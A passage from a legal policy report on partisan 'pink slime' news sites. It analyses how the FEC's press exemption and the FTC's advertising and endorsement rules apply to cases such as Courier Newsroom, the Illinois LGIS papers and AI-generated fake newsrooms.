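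The FEC has still not drawn the boundary. After the court sent the case back, the agency dismissed the complaint a second time, citing its discretion over which cases to pursue. The Federal Election Commission (2024) said in a court filing that five commissioners had also told staff to draft a proposed rule for allocating expenses under the exemption. A district judge decided in January 2025 that this response complied with the court's order, and the Campaign Legal Center appealed the next month, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Appeals court affirms summary judgment in CLC v. FEC* (2024). The FEC lost its quorum that spring and had adopted no such rule by August 2026. A site that worked with a campaign in the midterms therefore had only the court's distinction between direct and loosely connected costs to guide it.

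## The exemption for news organizations

If the Alaska Navigator counts as a news outlet, One Nation can probably pay Meta to promote an article ending "Vote for Dan Sullivan" without putting a disclaimer on the ad or reporting the cost, because the press exemption would remove both duties. Under the exemption, the cost of news, commentary and editorials is not campaign spending unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. An outlet can also give a candidate publicity that would be an illegal contribution from any other corporation. The exemption also helps keep an outlet's donors private, because exempt money doesn't count toward the $1,000 a year that can make a group a political committee.

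### The statute and the test

Congress created the exemption in 1974. According to a House report from that year, it was meant to protect the "unfettered right" of the press to cover and comment on campaigns. According to the Federal Election Commission's analysis of Courier Newsroom, the statute does not count "any news story, commentary, or editorial" as campaign spending if it reaches the public through a broadcaster, newspaper, magazine or "other periodical publication". The exemption does not apply if a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. FEC regulations extend the exemption to websites and to "any cost incurred in covering or carrying" such material.

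The FEC decides whether the exemption applies by asking three questions:

1. Is the publisher a "press entity"? The statute doesn't contain that term. The FEC looks for a publisher that is "in the business of producing on a regular basis" news stories, commentary or editorials. No single fact is decisive.
2. Does a party, political committee or candidate own or control the publisher?
3. Was the publisher performing a "legitimate press function" when it did the thing in dispute?

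The FEC took the questions about ownership and press function from *Reader's Digest Association v. FEC*, a 1981 decision by a federal court in New York. The judge imagined a partisan newspaper that hired "an army of incognito propaganda distributors" to denounce a candidate on street corners on Election Day, and sent out trucks with loudspeakers to do the same. The exemption would not cover these activities, because they have nothing to do with selling newspapers.

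To identify a legitimate press function, the FEC asks whether the material is available to the general public and whether it resembles what the publisher ordinarily issues. The second question comes from *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life*, a 1986 Supreme Court case about an anti-abortion group that published a newsletter and then a "Special Edition" about an election. The Court ruled that the exemption did not protect the Special Edition because nothing about it connected it with the normal newsletter. The FEC derives what it calls "considerations of form" from that case. It asks whether the publisher produced the disputed item in the same way as its other material, with the same people, review and distribution.

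A publisher can favor one party in every article, and even tell readers how to vote, without losing the exemption.

The rules are much stricter for an outlet that a party, political committee or candidate controls. It can claim the exemption only for genuine news accounts in a publication of general circulation, and only if its campaign news gives opposing candidates "reasonably equal coverage." A pink slime site owned by a super PAC would almost certainly fail that test, so a site's eligibility depends heavily on its owner's legal form.

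### How the exemption grew

The FEC once applied the exemption more strictly. *Distinguishing Journalism from Political Influence Operations* (Napoli, 2025) describes a 1980s case in which the FEC denied the exemption to a California pamphlet called "Republican Spoken Here". The pamphlet contained no real news stories, didn't look like a periodical, and was funded by political donations instead of subscriptions. Few of the networks in this report would have a strong claim to the exemption if the FEC still considered where a publisher's income came from.

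The FEC's *AO 2005-16* shows that by 2005 a publisher needed very little to qualify for the exemption. (An advisory opinion, or AO, is the FEC's answer to someone who asks in advance whether a plan is legal.) A former Democratic senator, a Democratic activist and a software designer founded Fired Up, the company that asked. It ran three state websites and a national one, planned up to fifteen state sites, and called its content "unabashedly progressive". It had no paid employees. The sites carried some original reporting but mostly quoted other websites' articles, with summaries and comments. The FEC held that Fired Up was a press entity and compared its sites to a newspaper or magazine. But it stressed that the company kept editorial control, since the activist wrote most of the content and had the final say over all of it.

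In 2008 the FEC gave the same answer to Melothé, a company planning an internet television station to cover campaigns. Its programs would probably feature and support only Democratic candidates, and would appeal especially to those candidates' supporters and volunteers. The opinion suggests that an outlet can qualify for the exemption even if it publishes little besides one party's campaign news.

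The FEC most recently extended the exemption in April 2025, when *Advisory Opinion 2025-04* applied it to the Government Accountability Institute, a charity that investigates what it calls crony capitalism. The institute publishes books, reports and podcasts, and its employees made about 250 media appearances in 2024. The exemption covers both its publications and its employees' appearances on other companies' programs. Other groups can rely on the opinion if their activity is the same in every material respect. Pink slime operators who promote candidates might struggle to show that, because the institute told the FEC that it never endorses or opposes anyone.

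Regular publication seems to matter most. Morgan's (2020) *Proposed Amicus Curiae Brief of the Institute for Free Speech* contrasts two opinions about Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit. In 2004 the FEC refused to exempt its documentary urging people to vote against John Kerry, noting that the group had made only two documentaries since 1988. By 2010 Citizens United had released fourteen films in six years, and the FEC granted the exemption. Morgan also cites a case in which Maine regulators denied a press exemption to a website that appeared just before an election for governor and closed shortly before the vote.

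In January 2022, FEC lawyers wrote that the agency appeared never to have found that a publisher was not a press entity. "Republican Spoken Here" may be an exception, although the FEC also treated its publisher as a political committee. Either way, the FEC almost never rules against a publisher on the first question, which is whether it is a press entity.

### Courier Newsroom

The lawyers made that remark in MUR 7789, the most important case on partisan local news. Americans for Public Trust, a conservative watchdog group, complained in September 2020 that Courier was a political committee posing as a newsroom and should register and name its donors. The complaint's main exhibit was a June 2019 memo in which Tara McGowan, who headed both Courier and its owner ACRONYM, described a plan for local news sites in seven states. According to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, McGowan wrote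 about delivering stories to "strategic segments of voters" and approaching Democratic campaigns for potential stories. She had picked the states for their political importance, and she expected "a direct impact on the 2020 elections".

Courier replied that the newsroom described in the memo was never created. The lawyers were not persuaded, because McGowan wrote the memo three months after Courier was incorporated and described the launch in the past tense, and Courier's seven sites matched her list of target states.

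The lawyers also examined Courier's Facebook ads. In April 2020 Courier published an article about Max Rose, a Democratic congressman from New York, that repeated a press release almost word for word. (The lawyers attributed the release to Rose's campaign, but their link leads to his congressional office.) Courier then spent between $9,000 and $10,500 to promote the article, almost entirely to New Yorkers. In the final weeks before the election, it spent at least $16,000 promoting an article about Abigail Spanberger, a Virginia congresswoman, and at least $13,000 on one about Hiral Tipirneni, a candidate in Arizona. The Tipirneni article set out her platform and linked to her campaign's website. Nearly everything Courier paid to promote in that election cycle mentioned a Democratic candidate for federal office or the candidate's opponent.

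The lawyers recommended dismissing the case anyway. In earlier cases, they wrote, the FEC had considered "what an entity regularly does, not why it does it". They gave the most weight to the facts that Courier had hired experienced journalists from outlets such as *Vice*, *The Daily Beast* and *The New York Times*, and that it published many stories unrelated to elections. They also saw no sign that Courier produced its election stories differently from the others, so the election stories satisfied the considerations of form.

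The commissioners agreed 6–0 in March 2022. They adopted the lawyers' draft analysis with changes from the office of Sean Cooksey, a Republican commissioner, according to the FEC's *MUR #7789 Courier Newsroom, Inc*. The published analysis omits the articles about Rose, Spanberger and Tipirneni and the lawyers' view that Courier may have been founded partly to elect Democrats, so the case looks easier than it was.

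The commissioners gave weak evidence that Courier covered "both political and nonpolitical topics". They cited four articles, all about politics or public policy: the Biden administration's education and training programs, Michigan mothers who wanted paid sick leave, young Black voters who could decide the election for Biden, and free college. Courier probably published enough other material to justify the finding, but nobody seems to have counted how much.

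On ownership, the complaint alleged that ACRONYM spent millions of dollars helping to elect progressive candidates. The commissioners answered that this did not make ACRONYM, a 501(c)(4) group, a political party, political committee or candidate. They also cleared ACRONYM and McGowan, writing that the provisions cited in the complaint "do not appear to contemplate liability for an entity's owners or officers". Those provisions cover registration, recordkeeping and reporting as a political committee, so the remark doesn't settle whether an owner who buys ads in its own name has duties of its own.

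One Nation could use the same defense, because it is also a 501(c)(4) group that owns its news sites. It works closely with the Senate Republicans' super PAC, but a complainant would have to show that the super PAC controls the sites, not just that the two groups cooperate.

### The Illinois papers

The FEC had already seen a case in which a political committee's money was much more closely tied to the newsroom. MUR 7148 concerned the "faux newspapers" that Illinois voters complained about in 2016. Dan Proft, a Chicago radio host, partly owned their publisher, Local Government Information Services (LGIS). He was also the treasurer of a federal super PAC, Liberty Principles PAC, and ran a state committee with nearly the same name.

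The Federal Election Commission pieced together how money could have reached the papers:

1. In 2014 the federal super PAC raised $1.78 million, all but $2,000 of it from Richard Uihlein, who later backed groups that paid Metric Media.
2. It passed $1.8 million to the state committee that year and another $15,000 in the 2016 election cycle.
3. Between February and October 2016 the state committee paid $329,082 to a company called Newsinator for "advertising - newspaper".
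4. Newsinator, which Brian Timpone reportedly owned, had distributed the papers until LGIS took over in August 2016.

This route is plausible but unproven. The state committee spent about $9.9 million on Illinois races in 2016 and had other sources of income, so nobody can say whose money paid for the papers. The committee listed the payments to Newsinator as support for state candidates.

Until the fall of 2016, most of the papers' websites stated that Liberty Principles PAC was funding the print edition. Later versions credited only "advocacy groups who share our beliefs in limited government".

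The federal complaint was about two August 2016 articles on Tonia Khouri, a Republican candidate for the US House, in one of the papers, the DuPage Policy Journal. One article had a one-sentence introduction and about 120 words from her Facebook page. The other quoted about 80 words from a video in which she addressed mothers. The complainant argued that the super PAC had paid to republish campaign material in coordination with Khouri, which would make the articles an illegal contribution.

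Proft swore that the federal super PAC had not paid for the papers and that he had no day-to-day control over their stories. In its response, the super PAC did not address the transfers to the state committee. LGIS did not name its other owners. The complaint did not name the state committee or Newsinator, so neither had to respond to it.

The FEC could not tell whether a political committee owned or controlled the papers, and it left open whether the exemption applied. It could dismiss the case without deciding this because the articles contained no express advocacy and it saw no evidence that Khouri or her campaign had any part in them, although Proft had raised money for her and attended her events. The commissioners dropped the remaining claim, about republishing her material, partly because the quotations were brief.

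Napoli, a Duke University professor who also co-wrote the study of Metric Media's automated stories, objects that the FEC, unlike complainants, can compel people to produce records. He argues that by expecting the complainant to work out the ownership, the FEC encouraged operators to make their arrangements "as opaque and convoluted as possible". That seems right, although a full investigation might still have found no violation in two short articles. Its main value would have been an answer for the whole network, which listed more than thirty publications.

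Better evidence of contact with campaigns emerged in 2023, when, as Napoli recounts, *The Washington Post* found that Republican campaigns in Illinois had used a private online portal to request stories from the LGIS network. Campaigns could suggest interview subjects, supply questions and submit opinion pieces for the sites to print unchanged. The Khouri complaint had lacked such evidence, and the FEC had closed the case four years earlier.

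### A site with no reporters

Napoli noted in January 2025 that the FEC had not yet considered how AI-generated stories affect press status, and the commission does not appear to have ruled on the question since. The analysis below is therefore not settled law.

Suppose a 501(c)(4) group owns a site called the Cedar County Ledger, where a language model writes forty stories a day. Most are about gas prices, school enrollment and high school sports, and two praise a Senate candidate. One employee picks the topics and glances at the headlines, and nobody does any reporting.

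The Ledger would easily satisfy the FEC's requirement of regular publication. Citizens United needed six years and fourteen films to build its record, whereas a program can produce many daily articles for a few dollars. The Ledger has no reporters, and having them was one of the two facts that helped Courier most, but Fired Up qualified with no paid staff and mostly secondhand material. Fired Up did have a person who controlled its content. The Ledger's employee has some control too, though much less.

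The filler stories would help considerably, because they make publication regular and supply the non-electoral content that the FEC counted in Courier's favor. They would help even if hardly anyone read them. Metric Media's filler rarely reached a front page, but an FEC lawyer checking the websites for non-electoral articles would have found thousands. Neither the statute nor the regulations define a "news story", and the FEC has avoided judging the quality of journalism, though a skeptical commissioner might still object that a paragraph of gas prices is only data. The Melothé opinion suggests that the Ledger might qualify even without filler, but filler costs so little that an operator has every reason to include it.

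The considerations of form include whether a publisher produced a disputed article in "the same manner, using the same people" as its own usual output, not whether a normal newspaper would have produced it that way. At the Ledger, one program writes everything, from the article praising the candidate to the report on gas prices. The Ledger would therefore do better on this point than Metric Media did in 2020. Metric Media used templates for the filler while people wrote much of the political material, so a complainant could have argued that the political stories came from different people working in a different manner. An operator who replaces those writers with a language model removes that difference.

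The FEC could read the phrase more strictly. A publisher isn't "using the same people" if it uses none, and it can't give an article "the same review" as its others if nobody reviews any of them. That reading would fit the emphasis on editorial control in the Fired Up opinion. But an operator could satisfy it by having one person approve each day's articles, so it would exclude only sites that don't do even that.

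Under the existing decisions, distribution is probably no better a ground for objection. The Ledger's operator would presumably buy ads for the two political stories and not for the other thirty-eight, but Courier did much the same. The lawyers found almost no paid promotion of Courier's non-election stories and still saw no difference in distribution that mattered. The Ledger would therefore probably keep the exemption.

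Metric Media's clients have a weaker claim to the exemption than the owner of a site like the Ledger. The regulation protects a publisher's cost of covering or carrying news. When a PAC pays a publisher to run a particular article about a candidate, the payment looks more like an ad purchase, and Proft's state committee labeled its payments to Newsinator as advertising. The commissioners in the Courier case held that gifts to Courier were not contributions, but those gifts were for general operations, not the purchase of a story. The exemption may therefore protect a publisher but leave a client who buys an article with the same duties as an advertiser, though the FEC has not said so.

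### Paying to promote an article

The Courier analysis indicates that the exemption covers ads as well as articles, which matters because pink slime sites depend heavily on ads to find readers. The commissioners found that even the "targeted promotion of stories that extol certain federal candidates" was a legitimate press function.

The FEC had a chance to reconsider in a case about *The Washington Post*, a newspaper with real reporters. In October 2024, just before the presidential election, the *Post* paid to promote articles on social media, including some critical of Donald Trump. The Center for American Rights, a conservative legal group, filed a complaint that became MUR 8342, and the Trump campaign filed a similar one. The complainants accepted that the exemption covered the articles, but argued that an ad for an article is not itself news and that buying one is not a cost of covering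 or carrying the news.

The *Post* answered that it had advertised its most popular articles to gain readers and subscribers, and had not coordinated with anyone. In the FEC's *Enforcement Priority System Dismissal Report*, the agency's lawyers wrote that the newspaper "appears to have been acting within its legitimate press function", because the articles were available to everyone and looked like its usual reporting. They also rated the matter a low priority. The commissioners dismissed it by four votes to none in February 2025, using their discretion over which cases to pursue, according to the FEC's *MUR #8342 The Washington Post*. The dismissal gives publishers considerable reassurance, but it does not formally settle whether the exemption covers this kind of advertising.

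The *Post*'s explanation would be less convincing for a site that sells no subscriptions, and One Nation presumably doesn't promote the Alaska Navigator to make money from readers. But the FEC has never required a commercial motive, and Courier told the commission that local journalism no longer paid for itself and that it had to buy an audience.

Courier went further in 2024 by running Snapchat ads that promoted Kamala Harris. NOTUS's *A Shadowy Newsroom Is Paying for Unmarked Kamala Harris Ads on Snapchat* reported that the company had spent $880,000 on the platform since the beginning of September, more than any other political advertiser there except the Harris campaign. Fewer than half of its more than 100 ads contained explanatory journalism. The rest showed Harris, her representatives or her supporters making the case for her. Nearly 20 had no Courier logo or link to a Courier article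 and identified Courier only by the advertiser's name at the top of the screen.

One of these ads showed people in Nevada standing in front of Harris-Walz signs and explaining why they were voting for Harris. It ended by displaying the campaign's logo and directing viewers to its website. The ad cost just over $3,000 and reached about 180,000 users. A Courier spokesperson told NOTUS that the company promoted "original explainer news content" and that the FEC had unanimously upheld its rights as a media company. She did not directly answer questions about the unbranded clips.

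The 2022 decision concerned only articles on Courier's own websites and ads that led to them. In its Courier analysis, the FEC quoted its earlier advisory opinion that the exemption "covers press activity, not campaign activity by a press entity". An ad that carries a campaign's logo and sends people to the campaign's website looks like campaign activity. It also resembles the Special Edition in *Massachusetts Citizens for Life*, since nothing in it connects it with the publisher's normal work. Courier could reply that it was issuing such ads routinely by late 2024, so they had become part of its normal work. If the FEC accepted that argument, a publisher could bring almost any kind of ad under the exemption by running enough of them.

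Without the exemption, the Nevada ad would very probably have needed a full disclaimer, because Courier paid a platform to show it and it urged a vote for Harris. Courier would also have had to report the cost. If the ad reused material from the Harris campaign, it might also have been an illegal corporate contribution.

### Two proposals for changing the test

Napoli wants the FEC to apply the exemption more strictly. He argues that a glance at some websites was not enough to decide the Courier case, though he doesn't claim that the FEC decided it wrongly. He proposes that a press entity should devote at least half its budget, or perhaps half its workforce, to producing and distributing "actual journalism". He advises against requiring a minimum number of articles, since small newsrooms publish irregularly and AI can produce any number. He also wants the FEC to trace ownership as thoroughly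 as Columbia's researchers did with Metric Media, including through technical records that link websites.

If a political committee, party or candidate turned out to control an outlet, Napoli would have the FEC examine the outlet's articles over many months. He offers as a model his study with Royal, which found that in the states where Trump's allies disputed the 2020 result, the number of human-written stories fell by between 64% and 95% after Congress certified it. A newsroom that cuts its reporting this much when a political dispute ends was probably created for that dispute. Napoli and Royal repeated the argument in a December 2025 journal article, *Distinguishing Journalism from Political Influence Operations*.

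The budget rule would probably exclude fewer sites than Napoli hopes. The Cedar County Ledger has almost no expenses except publishing, and its only employee works on the site, so it would pass unless the FEC decided that its articles weren't "actual journalism", which would mean judging quality after all. Courier might pass too, because spending on promoting articles arguably counts as spending on distribution. Studying an outlet's output over time is the better idea, but Napoli would mostly reserve it for outlets that a committee controls. Courier and One Nation's sites have or had 501(c)(4) owners, so the FEC would not use this method on them.

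Losing the exemption would not automatically reveal an outlet's donors. The lawyers in the Courier case doubted that Courier's major purpose was electing federal candidates, and without that purpose it would not have been a political committee even if the exemption had not applied. An article on the owner's own site would still not need a disclaimer. A stricter test would most affect paid ads and mailed papers that contain express advocacy, and outlets that work with campaigns.

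By contrast, *Statement of Reasons of Commissioner Sean J. Cooksey*, published a month after he voted to dismiss the Courier complaint, argues that the FEC should stop asking whether a publisher is a press entity. Cooksey considers the question unconstitutional because it gives professional news companies a freedom that belongs to everyone. He also considers it unworkable, noting that the agency had over the years looked at such things as a publication's binding, frequency and revenue sources, none of which is in the statute. He would keep only the questions about ownership and legitimate press function. Axios' *FEC tosses case against progressive news network* presented his statement as evidence that some in the agency wanted to go beyond the Courier decision.

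Cooksey has a point about the vagueness of the test, and publishers almost never fail the press-entity question that he would drop. But he would also define a legitimate press function to include the cost of distributing news, commentary, editorials "and other constitutionally protected speech", whether someone publishes it "regularly or sporadically". Because campaign ads are constitutionally protected speech, his definition, read literally, would exempt almost any political message from a group that no party, committee or candidate controls. It would also protect a website that appeared two weeks before an election and vanished afterwards, which the requirement of regular publication can still exclude.

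The commissioners faced a choice between these approaches in 2025, when the Government Accountability Institute asked for an advisory opinion. The FEC's *AO 2025-04 (Government Accountability Institute) Draft A* (2025) applied the usual test, including the press-entity question. The FEC's *AO 2025-04 (Government Accountability Institute) Draft B* (2025) called case-by-case decisions about who qualifies "a thorny endeavor" and proposed granting the exemption simply because the institute published news and commentary and no party, committee or candidate controlled it. According to the FEC's *Certification* (2025), the two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, voted for Draft A, and the two Republicans, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor, voted for Draft B.

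Neither draft got the four votes it needed, so the final opinion grants the exemption without giving a reason. Five days after it came out, Dickerson and Trainor published a Federal Election Commission statement on the *Washington Post* case and a similar one about National Public Radio. They predicted that all Americans would eventually enjoy the freedom the exemption gives the press. The FEC lost its quorum that spring before the commissioners could resolve their disagreement.

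## What the FTC's advertising rules cover

The FTC has treated advertising disguised as independent journalism as deceptive since the 1960s. It objects for much the same reason people usually object to pink slime, which is that readers think a message comes from a neutral source when it comes from someone with a stake in it. If One Nation sold a product and the Alaska Navigator reviewed it, the site would very probably be illegal. But the FTC regulates the selling of goods and services, and an article about a senator usually isn't selling either.

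### How the FTC decides that a message deceives

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC set out its test for deception in 1983 and repeated it in its 2015 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do about a product or service.

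The FTC judges the overall impression a message gives, so a true sentence in small print may not keep it from being deceptive. A message can be deceptive even if only a significant minority of reasonable people would misunderstand it. When an advertiser targets a particular group, the FTC considers how members of that group would understand the ad. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, or that the ad made a false claim about the product, because hiding the ad's source can be enough to make it deceptive.

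Most pink slime sites would easily meet the first part of this test. A Georgia voter could reasonably mistake the Peach State Post for an independent newspaper, because the site's name and layout encourage that belief. The FTC also presumes that it matters to consumers when an ad poses as a news article. But the deception must concern a product or service. Learning that One Nation owns the Alaska Navigator may change readers' minds about Dan Sullivan, but it doesn't affect anything they buy.

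### Advertising that passes for news

The FTC first dealt with advertising disguised as articles in 1967 and 1968, when it considered a newspaper column that promoted local restaurants by describing their dishes, chefs and prices as a food writer might. The FTC decided that readers would think the column was impartial and suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" beside it. It also warned that some ads imitate an article so exactly that even this label would be meaningless.

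Other advertisers disguised their ads more elaborately. In a 1996 case, a bookseller mailed an ad that looked like a book review torn from a magazine, with a ripped edge, part of an unrelated article on the back and a sticky note addressed to the recipient by first name. A 1989 case concerned a television ad for sunglasses that was made to look like an investigative consumer program.

The closest precedents for pink slime are cases from 2011 about websites that promoted weight-loss pills and other products. The sites had names that suggested a local television station, and they carried reporters' bylines, a "journalist's" account of testing the product, and comments from supposed readers. People reached the sites by clicking on ads that looked like news headlines, often on real news sites. One operator had put "Advertorial" in small print at the top of some pages, but the FTC still alleged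 deception. The three cases that the FTC cites all ended in agreed orders, so they are better evidence of what the agency will pursue than of how a court would rule in a contested case.

Pink slime operators use most of the same methods, including ads that look like headlines. They would also find the FTC's standard for notices harder to meet than the FEC's, because the FTC generally requires a disclosure to appear together with the misleading impression. If an ad looks like a news story in someone's feed, a notice on the linked page comes too late.

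### Undisclosed connections

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), or Endorsement Guides, cover praise that seems to come from someone other than the advertiser. An endorser can be a person, a group or an institution. If a news site runs a paid article that praises a product and presents the article as its own work, readers will probably take the praise as the site's own opinion, which would make the site an endorser.

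An endorser's link to the seller is a "material connection" if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The endorser or the advertiser must disclose it when a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect it. Payment, a family tie, a free product and a chance to appear on television can all count. The disclosure needn't include the sum or every detail, but it must tell people enough to judge how much the connection matters.

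The notice must also be hard to miss and, online, unavoidable. In an FTC example, an influencer discloses a vitamin company's payments only on a profile page. The FTC considers this inadequate because people who see the posts could easily miss it. Readers of the Alaska Navigator could also easily miss One Nation's name in the footer.

Two of the FTC's other examples are even closer to pink slime. In one, a trampoline manufacturer sets up a website that appears to belong to an independent trampoline institute, and the site is deceptive because it isn't independent. In the other, a site that ranks headphones accepts money for higher places. The FTC considers disclosure insufficient in that case because the payments determine the rankings. By that reasoning, a site that sells favorable verdicts on products can't make the practice lawful by disclosing it.

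The 2023 guides define "product" to include a service, brand, company or industry. A favorable article about the natural gas industry could therefore qualify as an endorsement even if it named no company. The definition does not mention candidates, parties or ballot measures.

### Two rules with penalties

The Endorsement Guides and the 2015 statement are the FTC's interpretations of Section 5. Ignoring them does not break a separate law, so the FTC would have to show that the particular ad was deceptive. The FTC's formal rules are stronger because breaking one can lead to civil penalties. They became more useful to the agency in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use the legal provision it had relied on for decades to recover consumers' money.

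The rule on reviews and testimonials took full effect in October 2024. One provision forbids a business to falsely present a website or organization it controls as a source of independent opinions about a type of product the business sells. The FTC sent companies warning letters about the rule in December 2025, and its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. According to FTC staff, a business that expressly calls such a site independent can't correct the falsehood by disclosing its ownership elsewhere. If the site only implies independence, a disclosure might be enough.

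The same rule bans reviews by customers who don't exist. It doesn't generally ban AI-generated presenters in marketing, and it requires no AI label.

The FTC's rule against impersonating governments and businesses took effect in April 2024. It prohibits posing as a business that someone else runs or falsely claiming a connection with one. The FTC's examples include a website at "ntyimes.com", a near copy of the *New York Times*' address. Most pink slime operators instead invent a newspaper, such as the Milwaukee Metro Times, one of Local Report's sites. Giving a site a name that sounds like a newspaper's does not by itself break the rule.

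The FTC had also proposed to hold people liable for supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation. As it explained in the Federal Register (2024), several commenters feared that this would make companies liable for what customers did with ordinary services. The FTC left the provision out of the final rule and asked for more comments. It might have let the agency pursue some makers of AI tools, though only for impersonation in commerce.

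| FTC instrument | Legal force | Who may be liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 statement on ad formats | Interprets Section 5 | Mainly the advertiser; also a search engine that presents paid results as ordinary ones |
| Endorsement Guides | Interpret Section 5 | The advertiser; the endorser; ad agencies, PR firms and reputation managers that knew or should have known; a review site that sells rankings |
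| Reviews rule | Binding, with civil penalties | The business behind a falsely independent site; anyone in the business of writing or selling fake reviews, including a PR firm |
| Impersonation rule | Binding, with civil penalties | Whoever poses as a business or government body |

Publishers don't have their own row because liability under the FTC's instruments depends on what someone did, and a publisher can fall into several of these categories. An outlet that runs a disguised ad as its own recommendation is in a weaker legal position than one that only sells space to an advertiser.

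### Why political articles mostly fall outside

The 2015 statement applies only to commercial speech. The Supreme Court's main guidance on what counts as commercial speech is *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983). Youngs, a condom maker, wanted to mail unsolicited advertising to the public, but a federal law banned unsolicited mailings that advertised contraceptives. Some of the mailings were plain advertisements, and others were pamphlets about sexual health. One pamphlet, on venereal disease, mentioned Youngs only at the bottom of the last page. Youngs argued that the pamphlets deserved the fuller protection the First Amendment gives to discussion of public issues.

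The Court pointed to three features of the pamphlets. Youngs conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to a product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. No single feature would have settled the matter, since newspapers are also published for profit and people can buy advertising space for political opinions. Together, the three features gave strong support for treating the pamphlets as commercial speech. The Court added that a company can't escape regulation of its ads by linking its product to a public debate. (Youngs won anyway, because the Court found the mailing ban unconstitutional even for commercial speech.)

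One Nation's fentanyl article had at most one of these features. One Nation paid to advertise it on Meta, but the article promoted no product, and nothing suggests that the group hoped to make money from it. Courts give speech about candidates some of the strongest protection in American law. A judge would almost certainly treat the article as political speech, however misleading its masthead was.

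An economic motive alone doesn't make an article commercial. If a drug company pays for a story supporting a bill that would increase its profits, that is political activity, because the company is trying to change the law. A story urging patients to ask for the company's new drug would be commercial. Many paid articles combine the two, and the FTC would have to argue each case separately.

Some commenters on the FTC's impersonation rule feared that it would reach parody and other noncommercial speech. When the FTC issued the rule, it answered that the rule did not cover impersonation "in connection with political or other non-commercial speech". In the same Federal Register notice, it said the rule's scope matched its authority under the FTC Act. That suggests the agency also sees political speech as outside Section 5, although it was writing about one rule, not announcing a general policy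 on political ads.

The FTC can sue a corporation only if the corporation operates for its own profit or that of its members. Trade associations can qualify because they work for their members' businesses. Genuine charities and genuine 501(c)(4) groups such as One Nation normally don't. But Courier Newsroom belongs to a company, and for-profit firms publish most of Metric Media's sites, so this limit doesn't protect them. The main obstacle to suing them is the content of their articles.

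### A site that sells favorable stories

Suppose a chain of dental clinics pays a local news site for an article about its painless new treatment, and a language model writes it under the site's name. The FTC's rules cover the chain as the advertiser and the site as the endorser, and a PR firm that set up the deal could also be liable. A clear disclosure of the payment must appear with the article, even though software wrote it.

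Next, the chain buys an article attacking a state bill that would cap dental fees. It still wants to make money, but the article is about legislation and recommends no dentist, so the FTC would have a much weaker case. Then a super PAC buys an article praising a Senate candidate. The site sells all three stories from the same price list and presents them the same way. The FTC's rules clearly entitle readers to know about the payment only for the story about the painless treatment.

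### The South Florida Standard

*The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’ in South Florida* (2026), a Florida Trib investigation republished by the public radio station WLRN, reported that the editor and reporters of the South Florida Standard did not exist. Their portraits and biographies were AI-generated, and the editor, Sofia Delgado, was presented as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. Someone produced their articles, three a day and four on Easter Sunday, by running other outlets' work through AI. Much of that work seems to have come from the website Florida Politics.

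A journalism professor traced the site's code to The Discoverability Company, a reputation-management firm in Philadelphia. Its founder, Drew Chapin, pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021 and now helps other people push unwanted articles about themselves down in search results. He acknowledged responsibility for the site and said he had set up 17 like it, with about 44,000 visitors in all. He showed a reporter how an AI assistant could build such a site in 15 minutes, starting with a $10 web address.

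At least nine of the invented staff members at the Standard and two related sites shared a name with someone accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The site's administrators called this a coincidence. That is hard to believe, because at times in 2023 every reporter on the homepage of one site, the San Francisco Download, had the same name as a convicted fraudster, and Chapin was one of those fraudsters. A flattering biography of a reporter might well compete in search results with news of a namesake's conviction. Chapin called the project an experiment in how search engines work and would neither confirm nor deny that any particular person was a client.

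The FTC names "reputation management companies" among the intermediaries that may be liable for deceptive endorsements, which would give it some basis for a case here. If a convicted financial adviser paid for a false biography to attract customers, that would look like deceptive promotion of a service. A case would be harder to bring if the client only wanted to rent an apartment or get a job. Either way, the FTC would need evidence of a client and of something for sale, and the investigation did not establish either.

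A case based on the fake newsroom alone would be even harder to build. The FTC's rules forbid inventing customers but don't specifically address inventing reporters, and a story about the state budget under Sofia Delgado's name doesn't promote a product. The administrators said they planned to sell the site to an investor in web addresses. If they had told a buyer that the reporters were real, that could have been deception in a sale, but the victim would have been the buyer, not the readers.

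The investigation found no political funder, so the Standard was not a pink slime site as this report uses the term. Yale political scientist Kevin DeLuca told the Florida Trib that sites like it have "obvious political uses" because they are ready to take a campaign's money and publish its article. If a campaign paid for an article, the site would be more troubling for voters but mostly beyond the FTC's reach.

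### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a reporter called Michael Chen, who was writing about an AI bill in Tennessee. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. His supposed employer, The Wire by Acutus, was a national news site that promised "independent reporting" but named no editors or owners. An AI detector classified 69% of its 94 articles as fully machine-written and 28% as partly machine-written.

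The site's own code is better evidence than detectors, which make mistakes. It contained a button for generating a draft and a field of questions for an "AI interviewer". Publicly accessible records showed that someone typically resolved all the problems the automated review flagged within 44 seconds, then published the article about ten seconds later. The software still rated 42 of the articles as needing revision when they were published.

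Johnston linked the site to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican PR firm. The firm's president, Patrick Hynes, had shared the site's articles and was quoted as an expert in one. Another article attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law restricting them. Novus lists as a client PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group, which had lobbied for the law. These links make it plausible that the site served the firm's clients, but no invoice or admission shows that anyone paid for a story.

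The evidence is weaker for Johnston's larger claim, that a super PAC funded mainly by OpenAI's president and one of its investors appeared to be behind the site. Another of Novus's clients is a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC, and the site's articles repeated many of the super PAC's arguments. Futurism called the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Johnston also has a stake in the subject: he works for a group that investigates AI companies, and he believes the same political operation attacked him online. By August 2026, both OpenAI and the super PAC had distanced themselves from the site, which had published nothing since his report, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*.

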